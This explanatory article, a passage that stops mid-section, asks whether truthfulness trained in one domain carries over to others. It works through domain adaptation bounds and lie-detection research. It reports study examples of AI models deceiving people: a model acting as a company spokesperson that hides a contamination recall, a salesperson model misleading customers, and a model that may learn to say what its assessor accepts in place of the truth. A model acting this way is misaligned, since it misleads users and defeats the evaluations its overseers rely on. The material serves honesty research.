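# When truthfulness learned in one domain carries over to others

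## What it means for truthfulness to carry over

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, partly by rewarding true answers over false ones. They can do this with only a limited set of questions, but users can ask about anything. How far the truthfulness carries over is a question of generalisation, meaning how a trained system behaves on inputs that were not in its training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a study that trained models to admit their mistakes, called how data shapes the generalisation of honesty "mostly an open question".

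Whether truthfulness carries over matters in practice because nobody can check a model's answers everywhere people use it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) notes that as uses multiply, developers find it harder to train for each situation. For some questions, there may be nobody competent to check the answers. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) compares a person judging a far more capable system to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Developers therefore train models on questions whose answers they can check and rely on transfer for the rest. For this reason, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed testing directly whether honesty generalises.

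### One model, three kinds of change

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes how to make a model invent less through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. In one version, the researchers asked a model for biographies of several thousand people, split each biography into single claims, discarded the claims that failed a check, and trained the model on the rest. If no claim in a biography passed, they replaced the biography with an apology for not knowing the person.

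A model with this training may face three kinds of shift once it is in use. A subject shift is a change in what people ask about, as when someone asks the model what a certain drug does. A format shift is a change in how they ask. The training examples were all single passages of prose, but a user may want a yes or no, or may ask follow-up questions for ten minutes. An incentive shift is a change in what the speaker gains by saying something false, as when a drug company makes the model its spokesperson.

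Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) reproduce a case of this sort in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. The operator tells the model that the company has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination and that its manager wants the emphasis on a packaging defect. When a customer asks whether the recall had anything to do with safety, the model replies that a packaging defect triggered it.

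More training on medical facts would not help here, since the relevant fact was in the instructions. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a model that acts as a salesperson and misleads the customer even though it has information about the product's weaknesses. The paper distinguishes such lies from hallucinations, the unintentional falsehoods that biography training targets. The recall case is also hard to interpret as a test of transfer from biographies, because the subject, format and incentive all change at once and a bad result could be due to any of the three.

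In machine-learning theory, a domain is a distribution of inputs together with the rule that gives the correct label for each input. Developers train a system on the source domain, and people then use it on the target domain. For example, the source could be requests for biographies and the target could be customers' questions about a product recall. The true answer about the recall does not depend on who pays for the answer, so a pure incentive shift changes the inputs but not the correct labels.

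### Truth, belief and confidence

Truthfulness is the umbrella term: saying what is true and not saying what is false. Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Evans and colleagues write the difference in logical form and add a third property for the beliefs themselves:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
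- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

If a model's beliefs are true and its statements match its beliefs, then its statements are true. Every false statement therefore involves a false belief or a mismatch between belief and statement, and these two problems can carry over to a new domain differently. A model might be as honest about pharmacology as it is about biographies and still say more false things about pharmacology because it knows less about it.

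The two-by-two below holds one statement fixed, "the recall was over a packaging defect", and varies what the speaker believes and what happened.

| | The cause was packaging | The cause was contamination |
|---|---|---|
| **The model believes it was packaging** | Honest and right | Honest and wrong |
| **The model believes it was contamination** | Dishonest, accidentally right | Dishonest and wrong |

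A grader who checks statements against the facts can tell whether they are true, but not whether the speaker believes them. A speaker can also say something true while believing it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes a well-known human example from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, believing he is elsewhere, and they find the comrade there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true.

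Factuality is the share of a model's claims that are correct. If eight of the ten claims in a biography are correct, its factuality is 80 per cent. Like honesty and truthfulness in the logical form above, this measure has a loophole, because a model that says very little has few chances to be wrong. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* therefore also counts refusals and the number of claims per answer. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) close the loophole by defining an honest model as one that answers what it knows and admits what it does not know, so declining a question it could have answered lowers its score. Because definitions differ in this way, two papers can both report that "honesty" transferred and mean quite different things.

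Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two, weighted by how often the model uses each level of confidence. Say a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 right, or 75 per cent, a gap of 15 points. On the other 40 it states 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right, or 60 per cent, so there is no gap. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

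A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to distrust. For example, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. AUROC reveals this problem. It is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If right answers are the positives and confidence is the score, that model gets 0.5, which is chance. A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.9 scores a random lie above a random honest answer nine times in ten. As Hopkins and colleagues point out, AUROC measures ranking regardless of the threshold. A detector can therefore keep a high AUROC in a new domain while its old threshold flags half the honest answers.

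### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

Measuring the rows of the table requires finding out what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a standard test for this in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the researchers know the correct value. A pressure prompt places the model in a situation where a false value would serve some purpose, such as drafting a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts, where a false value would serve no purpose. For yes-or-no propositions, they use two indirect questions to check that the model's related answers are consistent. A second language model extracts the value that the model commits to in each reply.

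The honesty score compares a model's statement under pressure with its neutral belief, and the accuracy score compares that neutral belief with the known value. Because the honesty score doesn't depend on the truth, a model that is mistaken about the poverty rate and repeats its mistake under pressure counts as inaccurate and honest.

The examples come in six types:

- facts widely known from training
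- facts that the operator's instructions supply (these need no neutral questions)
- standing by an earlier falsehood
- made-up statistics
- continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods
- writing disinformation on request

The designers left out obvious fiction, matters of opinion, and prompts that claim new evidence. Claims of new evidence might change the model's belief instead of tempting the model to contradict it.

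Ren and colleagues do not count evasive answers as lies, nor cases where the model shows no consistent belief. That is fair to the model, but it means a model can get a high headline score, which is one minus the share of lies, while rarely being honest. Of the models they tested in early 2025, the tiny Llama 3.2 1B lied least, in 13.1 per cent of cases, but it was honest in only 13.9 per cent. In the rest, it evaded the question or showed no consistent belief.

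The weak point is the word "belief". MASK uses it to mean an answer the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. Some evidence supports this definition. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. But Hopkins and colleagues raise the possibility that a model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while playing the part. The contradiction between its answers would then reflect a change of role rather than a lie.

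von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the matter by stipulation. They measure lies against the default belief, the answer that the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. Their reason is that a user exposed to a falsehood gets the same bad information whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. For the question of transfer this seems the right choice, at the price of counting some role-play as dishonesty.

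### A general disposition or local habits

Suppose the biography training worked, and the model now admits ignorance about obscure politicians. What did it acquire?

On one view, truthfulness is a general disposition. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a mechanism by which narrow training could have wide effects. A language model first learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example then works as evidence about the assistant's character, and the model moves towards the sort of character that would give that answer. A character who admits not knowing a politician's birthplace is probably careful about drug doses too. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the hypothesis in terms of traits of the whole model rather than separate responses to separate tasks.

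The rival explanation is that the model learned a habit, roughly "apologise when a request for a biography names an unfamiliar person". Marks and colleagues describe the view behind this explanation, that AI assistants are shallow systems that match a user's input to their training data. Such a habit would still help with requests that resemble the training examples.

If honesty is a general disposition, training it in one domain should change behaviour everywhere, including in domains that look nothing like the training data. If it is a bundle of local habits, the gains should shrink as the test becomes less like that data. A model trained on biographies should improve on biographies of new people in either case, so that test can't distinguish between the two.

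New cases can differ from the training data by different amounts. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that has learned to recognise forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new to it but falls between familiar cases. A six-tined fork is outside the range in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is outside it in several. All three are usually called "out of distribution", so the term doesn't indicate how far a case is from the training data. Unless people who explain truthfulness as a set of local habits fix the measure of distance before the test, they can explain any failure afterwards by calling the target far away.

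In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) study a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They suggest that the space of activations contains directions of every degree of generality that separate true from false. Some of these directions work in all domains, some in a few, and some in only one. If behaviour follows the same partly shared structure, truthfulness should transfer strongly between some pairs of domains and not at all between others, and surface resemblance may not reveal which pairs those are.

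Training in one domain finds a rule that works there, often a mixture of general and local ingredients. If that rule fails in another domain, training did not isolate a general rule, but one may still exist. Likewise, when a rule does carry over, there may also be purely local rules alongside it.

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people, including about honesty in children. They debate whether character traits or situations better explain behavior, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) extends that debate to language models.

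### What each kind of evidence can show

Domain adaptation theory covers learning in one domain and predicting in another. It gives conditions under which error in the second domain is guaranteed to be at most a certain amount. The theory cannot establish whether a given model meets those conditions, and a model that doesn't meet them may still do well.

A related family of methods trains on several domains at once and looks for features that support the same final rule in all of them. If such features exist, they are good candidates for whatever carries over. However, the evidence covers only the training domains, so a feature that held up across biographies, film plots and medical terms may never have been tested where there was an incentive to lie.

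Researchers can also train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, on the model's activations. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the probe uses the activations at the last word of a claim to predict whether a reference article supports the claim. If a probe works on unfamiliar subjects, the activations there still contain information that correlates with truth, but that information may not influence the model's output. Von Klinski and colleagues also warn that a probe may track how likely a sentence is, or whether an answer follows instructions, rather than truth, if these correlated with truth in the probe's training data.

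Training experiments come closest to testing the question directly. Researchers fine-tune a model in one domain, test it in others, and compare it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, so any difference between the two is an effect of the intervention. The comparison doesn't establish exactly what carried over, because a model that has only become more hesitant will also make fewer false claims about drugs.

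Correlations are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret. If models that are honest in one situation also tend to be honest in another, the cause could be a single disposition that produces honesty in both. It could also be differences in the models' general ability, or developers' habit of training for both situations at once.

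## What the domain adaptation bounds say

Domain adaptation theory deals with rules that answer yes or no, whereas language models write free text. To apply the theory to truthfulness, we can treat the model as a rule h that takes a claim and either asserts it (1) or does not (0). A function f gives 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The model's error in a domain is the share of claims there on which h and f differ. Asserting a false birthplace counts as an error, and so does failing to assert the true one. The same setup covers honesty if f instead gives 1 for claims the model believes and 0 for all others.

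Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a recasting of this kind. They turn a language model into a classifier by counting a text as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and they test the classifier on an even mixture of valid texts and errors. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. (Two corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated.)

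That result is a lower bound on false output, while a domain adaptation bound is an upper bound on the classifier's error, so together they do not guarantee anything about what a model writes. For example, a rule might accept every correct birthday and reject 99 per cent of the wrong ones. On an even mixture of right and wrong dates, its error would be only 0.5 per cent. But each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the rule would accept three or four of them along with the right one. A model that picked at random among the accepted dates would be wrong nearly four times in five.

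The recasting also leaves out the choice of what to mention. As with factuality, a model can avoid false output by saying very little. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the extreme case of a model whose only sentence is "I am a language model". In the painkiller example, the theory wouldn't count it as a failure if a model wrote only true sentences and never mentioned the contamination. The theory also assumes that claims come from a fixed distribution, while in practice a model's own output determines which claims come up. The bounds therefore fit probes, lie detectors and models answering yes-or-no questions fairly well, but a chatbot's essay badly.

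### Deriving the bound

The standard results come from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write ε_S(h) for the error of rule h in the source domain and ε_T(h) for its error in the target domain. Their Theorem 1 holds for any rule:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁ + (difference between the labelling rules)

Here d₁ is twice the largest difference between the two domains' probabilities for any one set of inputs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last term is how often the same input has different correct answers in the two domains. This rate can depend on which domain the inputs are drawn from, and the bound uses the smaller value.

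The proof first marks h on the source claims against the target's answers instead of the source's. This changes the error by at most the share of source claims on which the two sets of answers differ. The proof then replaces the source claims with target claims, which changes the error by at most d₁.

For truthfulness, the labelling term should usually be close to zero, because the truth of a self-contained claim doesn't depend on who asks about it or why. The term grows only when the input omits context that determines whether the claim is true. For example, "the minister resigned last week" doesn't specify which minister or which week.

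If the source contains only biographical claims and the target only claims about drugs, the set of all biographical claims has probability 1 in the source and 0 in the target, so d₁ equals 2. The theorem's upper bound on the error rate is then greater than 2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues add that nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

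Their Theorem 2 counts only the differences between domains that could matter to the learner. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of rules the learner can end up with. Write ε_S(h, h′) for how often two rules disagree on source claims, and ε_T(h, h′) for how often they disagree on target claims. The HΔH-divergence, written d from here on, is twice the largest gap between these two numbers for any pair of rules in H:

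d = 2 × max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|

Let g be the rule in H with the lowest sum of source and target error. That sum is the ideal joint error, λ = ε_S(g) + ε_T(g).

The derivation relies on the fact that if h gives the wrong yes-or-no answer about a claim, then either g is wrong too or h and g disagree.

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(g) + ε_T(h, g). This applies the fact to the target claims.
2. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(g) + ε_S(h, g) + |ε_T(h, g) − ε_S(h, g)|. This swaps disagreement in the target for disagreement in the source and adds the gap between them.
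3. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(g) + ε_S(h, g) + ½d. The gap for h and g cannot exceed the largest gap for any pair.
4. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(g) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(g) + ½d. If h and g disagree on a source claim, one of them is wrong about it.
5. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ. The two errors of g add up to λ.

In words, target error is at most source error plus half the divergence plus the ideal joint error.

The full theorem has one more term to account for estimating d from samples. With m unlabelled examples from each domain, the term is 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The VC dimension of H, v, measures how flexible H is by the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

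The sampling term can be very large. Ben-David and colleagues applied their theory to product reviews, using linear rules with a VC dimension of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews and 95 per cent confidence, the sampling term is about 9.7, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each domain. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. The examples below leave out the sampling term, which makes the bound look tighter than it is.

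### The terms as claims about truthfulness

Source error is how often the model is wrong about new claims from the training domain. This term is easy to measure because developers chose a domain where they can check the answers.

The divergence d depends on all the rules the learner could have learned, which make up the set H. Suppose H contains the rules "assert what is true" and "assert what most web pages repeat". They might disagree on 2 per cent of biographical claims but on 40 per cent of claims about medicine, where popular myths are common. The gap is 38 percentage points, so d is at least 0.76 and the bound adds at least 0.38 to the source error. It adds the same amount even if training found the rule about truth, because Theorem 2 uses the same d for every rule in H.

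A small λ means that at least one rule in H is accurate in both domains. This is the part of the bound closest to the idea of truthfulness as a general disposition, although training may not find such a rule even if it exists. There is some evidence that λ is small for probes. Linear probes that Ying and colleagues trained on all their domains together did well on every dataset, whereas probes trained on one of the lying datasets had an AUROC of about 0.28, far below chance, on ordinary true and false statements.

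Measuring λ requires labelled data from the target, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of it to estimate λ well would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for the product reviews because they thought there was probably a single good rule for every product, which gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight. The same assumption is much harder to defend for truthfulness on questions nobody can check, since it means assuming that some rule the model could learn gets those questions right.

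Adding rules to the hypothesis class H can raise d but never lower it, because there are more pairs of rules that might disagree. It can also lower λ but never raise it, because there are more candidates for g. A large neural network can represent many rules, so its λ is probably small and its d is probably near the maximum.

### Estimating divergence by telling the domains apart

A simpler quantity, the H-divergence, can be approximated without knowing which claims are true. It is twice the largest difference, for any single rule in H, between how often the rule answers yes in the two domains. Ben-David and colleagues show how to compute it when H also contains the opposite of each of its rules. They label every source example 0 and every target example 1, then find the rule in H that best predicts these labels. If its error rate on equal numbers of source and target examples is e, the H-divergence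 is 2(1 − 2e), which ranges from 0 when the rule does no better than chance to 2 when it makes no errors.

However, Theorem 2 uses the HΔH-divergence, which can be large even when the H-divergence is 0. Suppose H contains only four rules: assert what is true, assert what is popular, and the opposite of each. In the source, half the claims are both true and popular, and half are neither. In the target, half are true but unpopular, and half are false but popular. Each rule asserts exactly half the claims in either domain, so the H-divergence is 0 and no domain classifier from H beats chance. But the truth rule and the popularity rule agree on every claim in the source and disagree on every claim in the target, so the HΔH-divergence is 2.

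Computing the HΔH-divergence exactly is intractable for the linear rules in the review experiment. Ben-David and colleagues note that the trained domain classifier gives a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, raise the same problem for neural networks, where approximating a maximum over all rules gives a value that is too low. Putting a domain classifier's estimate into Theorem 2 and getting a target error of at most 0.29 therefore doesn't guarantee that the error is that low. The estimate is more useful for showing that the bound is uninformative, because if an underestimate of d makes the bound useless, the true value does too.

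### A high ceiling is not a forecast of failure

If a model's source error is 0.05, the divergence between the domains is 0.4 and the ideal joint error is 0.04, the model's target error is at most 0.05 + 0.4/2 + 0.04 = 0.29. With the maximum divergence of 2, the bound is 0.05 + 2/2 + 0.04 = 1.09, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The table below shows the lowest possible ceiling, calculated from the error of the best domain classifier in H, with the source error and λ held fixed.

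| Error of the domain classifier | Divergence is at least | Ceiling on target error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| 2% | 1.92 | 1.05 |

Tossing a coin gives an expected error of 0.5, and the bound is no better than that once some rule in H can identify the domain a little over 70 per cent of the time. A person, or a classifier that reads a language model's activations, can tell a claim about a politician's career from a claim about a drug's side effects much more reliably than that. For most subject shifts in language models, we therefore know without testing the model that the bound will guarantee nothing better than a coin toss.

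A domain adaptation bound can be empty even when transfer is perfect. *Rift* (2026), a study of signs of deception inside language models, collected honest and false answers about 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. It trained a linear probe on a small Qwen model's activations for one subject at a time and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six transfers. A linear rule on the same activations could very probably tell national capitals from chemical symbols as well, so the divergence would be near 2 and the bound would give no reason to expect this transfer. The test is tiny, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have transferred by learning the surface structure of the answers instead of anything to do with deception.

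The four-rule example shows why the bound can't predict target error. The truth rule and the popularity rule both have a source error of 0. Since the truth rule is perfect in both domains, λ is also 0, and with d at 2 the upper bound on target error is 1 for both rules. The bound holds for both, but the truth rule's target error is 0 and the popularity rule's is 1. The target error therefore depends on which rule training picked, and the bound doesn't distinguish between them.

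Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give an example of the same weakness in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red, and is then tested on photographs in which that pixel is yellow. No one seriously expects it to fail, but the divergence can be at its maximum because the class may contain rules that respond to the pixel. They call the condition that the divergence be small "overly strong" and think it is almost never met in cases that matter.

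Their alternative applies when the learned rule and the best joint rule use only a few features, and these features have the same distribution in both domains. Then, with enough training data, the target error is at most the lowest source error any rule in the class achieves, plus λ, plus a small sampling error, no matter how else the domains differ. A second version covers rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, as a linear probe does.

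This seems a much better fit for truthfulness. If a probe read only an internal signal of truth, and that signal had the same distribution for biographies and drugs, the change of subject would not matter. But applying this requires knowing what the learned rule depends on, which good results in the source domain may not reveal. A feature that never varied in training, such as the absence of any reason to lie, could affect the rule once it changes. In the worst case, no learner can do well without some assumption linking the two domains.

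The divergence has a better record at ranking domains than at bounding error. In the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues used clothing reviews as the target and reviews of books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics as sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above a half, which made the ceiling on error too high to be useful, but classifiers trained on more distant sources did make more errors on clothing. A developer choosing which subjects to train on might use the divergence to rank them, although five kinds of product and a classifier that counts words and word pairs are weak evidence about language models. Fine-tuning experiments are needed to determine whether factuality follows the same pattern.

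### What a few labels from the target buy

Suppose the developers can pay pharmacists to check a small number of drug claims. They could then train or test on a weighted mixture of the two errors, with weight α on the target:

ε_α(h) = α ε_T(h) + (1 − α) ε_S(h)

Ben-David and colleagues show how far this mixture can be from the target error, which is what the developers care about:

|ε_α(h) − ε_T(h)| ≤ (1 − α)(½d + λ)

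The inequality follows from the argument for Theorem 2, which works in both directions and so limits the gap between source and target error to ½d + λ. The left side equals (1 − α) times that gap. With the earlier numbers, ½d + λ is 0.24, so the left side is at most 0.216 when the target has a weight of 0.1, and at most 0.12 when it has a weight of 0.5.

The weight can be chosen freely, so 50 drug claims among 1,000 could have a weight of 0.5 or even 1. But putting a large weight on a few examples makes the measured error noisier. The table shows this effect for one finished model, tested on 950 biographical claims and 50 drug claims. The third column gives the number of equally weighted claims that would produce the same noise, and the fourth gives the resulting 95 per cent margin, from the formula in the same paper.

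| Weight on drug claims (α) | Largest gap from target error | Equivalent number of claims | Sampling margin | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 950 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 190 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 88 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Given these numbers, the developers should ignore the biographies altogether. By checking 50 drug claims, they can estimate the model's error on drugs to within 19 points. With 950 biographical claims and a bound, they can estimate it only to within 28, and that assumes a divergence of 0.4, which is optimistic for two different subjects. For testing a finished model, even a small sample from the target domain gives a more precise estimate than the bounds do.

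Training is different because the learner is choosing among a huge number of rules, and 50 examples are too few to choose well. The source data help until there are about v/A² target examples, where v is the VC dimension and A is the total of ½d, λ and the sampling term. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with v at 1,601 and A at 0.715, roughly matching their review data, and get a threshold of 3,130 target examples. Beyond that, their bound favours discarding the source data, however much there is. A source closer to the target has a smaller A and stays useful for longer. If A were 0.24, the threshold would be about 28,000. In their experiments, the α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low test error each time.

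### What later versions change

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace the HΔH-divergence with a discrepancy distance that works for many measures of error besides right or wrong. This would matter for calibration, where 60 per cent confidence in a false claim is a smaller mistake than 99 per cent confidence. For yes-or-no errors, the discrepancy distance equals ½d.

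Realistic training may never produce the worst-case pair of rules in Theorem 2. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, therefore take an average over pairs, weighted by how much probability the learner gives each rule after training. The average is never larger than ½d. It also depends on what the learner learned, so the penalty could differ between the truth rule and the popularity rule. But their bound has its own version of λ, which they assume is small because they can't estimate it without target labels.

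*Beyond H-Divergence* (Shui, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions overlap, to inputs and labels together. This gives both lower and upper bounds on the target error, and allows for a target that is easier than the source. But two subjects with no texts in common have no overlap, so for a subject shift this measure has the same problem as d₁.

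Most later bounds also contain a term that, like λ, nobody can estimate. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks which ones do. Starting from this survey, Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 bounds. By their count, 22 had such a term, and none of the source papers had calculated the whole bound for a real case.

They then evaluated four bounds themselves, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under conditions chosen to favour the theory. All four bounds were above 1, which made them uninformative. Some became informative once the researchers set aside part of the training data to estimate in advance roughly where the trained network would end up. The tightest bound they could estimate reweights source examples to resemble the target, which works only if everything that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Images of digits can meet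 this condition, but it fails when a model that has seen only biographies faces questions about drugs.

### Applications to language models

Few papers apply these bounds to language models, and there seems to be no published bound of this type for truthfulness or honesty. *HySim-LLM* (2025) gives a bound of similar form for fine-tuned models, using distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of texts. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) uses the H-divergence to bound a detector's errors on unfamiliar subjects and models, but the detector identifies machine-written text, which may be true or false.

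*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the closest result in alignment research. Companies often lack the original safety data when they fine-tune a model that someone else made safe, so they mix in substitute data to preserve the safety training. The paper bounds how much safety the model loses, based on how far the substitute prompts and answers are from the originals.

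In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was originally trained on answers written by GPT-4. Substitute answers by GPT-4 preserved that training better than an older model's answers to the same prompts. The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but the bound's constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. The bound also uses total variation as the distance between sets of prompts. Total variation is d₁ without the factor of 2, so it is at its maximum whenever the two sets have no prompts in common.

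Informative guarantees for large models exist within a single domain. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study models trained by rewarding answers that a program can check. They note that VC dimension grows with the number of parameters and usually gives trivial bounds for language models. Their bound depends instead on the length of the shortest description they can find of the change training made to the model, and they compress that change by a factor of nearly 15,000 compared with standard fine-tuning. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries.

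Zhu and colleagues also extend the result to new domains, without a divergence term or λ. The extension requires labelled examples from the new domain, chosen independently of the model. Its only penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, much like the sampling margin for the 50 drug claims. This is a practical way to get a guarantee about drugs, because pharmacists can check a sample of the answers, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody is competent to check.

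## Why correct answers in one domain can fit more than one rule

In the four-rule example, the truth rule and the popularity rule both scored perfectly on the training claims but gave opposite answers about every target claim. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that for some problems no learner can avoid this kind of ambiguity, however many examples it gets, even if those include unlabelled examples from the target domain.

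### Three assumptions, two of which are needed

In their setting the learner receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. They study three assumptions about how the domains relate:

- **Similar inputs:** the HΔH-divergence is small.
- **One good rule:** some rule in the hypothesis class is accurate in both domains, so λ is small.
- **Same labelling:** any given input has the same correct answer in both domains. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift.

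| What holds | Does it guarantee learning without target labels? |
|---|---|
| Similar inputs and one good rule | Yes |
| Similar inputs and same labelling | No |
| One good rule and same labelling | No |

The "yes" follows from the bound in the previous section, as long as the hypothesis class isn't too flexible. Same labelling adds nothing to it. This is a problem for truthfulness, because same labelling is the only one of the three assumptions that developers can usually count on when a model moves from biographies to drugs.

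An example with 2,000 claims in a row, numbered from 1, shows why similar inputs and same labelling are not enough. Each rule in the hypothesis class is to assert every claim before some cut-off and none after it. The odd-numbered claims make up the source and the even-numbered ones the target. Any stretch of the row contains almost the same share of the source as of the target, so the divergence is at most 0.002. Suppose all the source claims are false, and the target claims are either all false or all true. Same labelling holds in either case, because no claim occurs in both domains.

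The learner sees the same data in both cases. Whatever it outputs, the target claims it gets wrong in one case are the ones it gets right in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. In at least one case, it is therefore wrong on at least half of the target claims. More data can't help, because it would also be the same in both cases. If the even-numbered claims are true, no single cut-off works well on both the source and the target, because its source and target errors add up to at least 1.

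The other failure is closer to the worry about truthfulness, because a good rule exists but the learner can't tell which one it is. Suppose the source claims are spread along a line, with the first 97 per cent true, the next 2 per cent false and the last 1 per cent true. The target claims all fall between source claims in that last stretch, and are either all true or all false. If they are true, "assert everything" makes no errors on the target and has a source error of 2 per cent. If they are false, "assert only the first 97 per cent" makes no errors on the target and has a source error of 1 per cent. So λ is at most 0.02 either way, but the learner can't tell from the data which rule to use.

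A developer might respond by giving more weight to the training claims that most resemble the target. Here that would switch the learner from the 97 per cent rule to "assert everything", because the source claims in the last stretch are true. The switch would reduce the learner's target error from 1 to 0 if the target claims are also true, but raise it from 0 to 1 if they are false. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to argue that reweighting can't be trusted when the only information about the target is unlabelled data.

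### What is true and what the assessor would accept

The worry is that a language model may learn the rule "say what the assessor would accept", where the assessor is whoever marks the answers in training, instead of the rule "say what is true". The two rules give the same answer wherever the assessor is right, so if developers train only on questions that people can check properly, every training example fits both.

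Giving true answers and giving answers that an assessor would accept are different rules, and they can produce different answers when the model has information that the assessor lacks. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model may have information that someone has tampered with the camera, even though nothing in the picture shows it. Someone who sees only the picture would accept the answer that all is well.

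Suppose the two rules never disagree in the source but disagree on 30 per cent of target cases. The lemma behind the bound, from Ben-David and colleagues, covers any two rules h and h′ in the hypothesis class:

|ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| ≤ ½d

It follows directly from the definition of d as twice the largest such gap. Let h be the truth rule and h′ the assessor rule:

|0 − 0.3| = 0.3 ≤ ½d

Half the divergence is therefore at least 0.3. Both rules have a source error of 0, and λ is 0 because the truth rule makes no errors in either domain. So the upper bound on target error is at least 0 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.3.

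The domain adaptation ceiling is often far above the actual error, but here a ceiling of 0.3 would match the assessor rule's target error. That rule is wrong exactly where it disagrees with the truth rule, which is on 0.3 of the target cases. Any guarantee that covers every rule in the class with a perfect training score must therefore allow an error of at least 0.3. A theorem could lower the ceiling only by using something other than the training score, such as a reason to think that training is more likely to produce the truth rule.

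### When the training labels are already wrong

So far we have assumed that the assessors made no mistakes in training. If they did make mistakes, the problem is different, and in one way worse, because training on their labels then rewards false answers.

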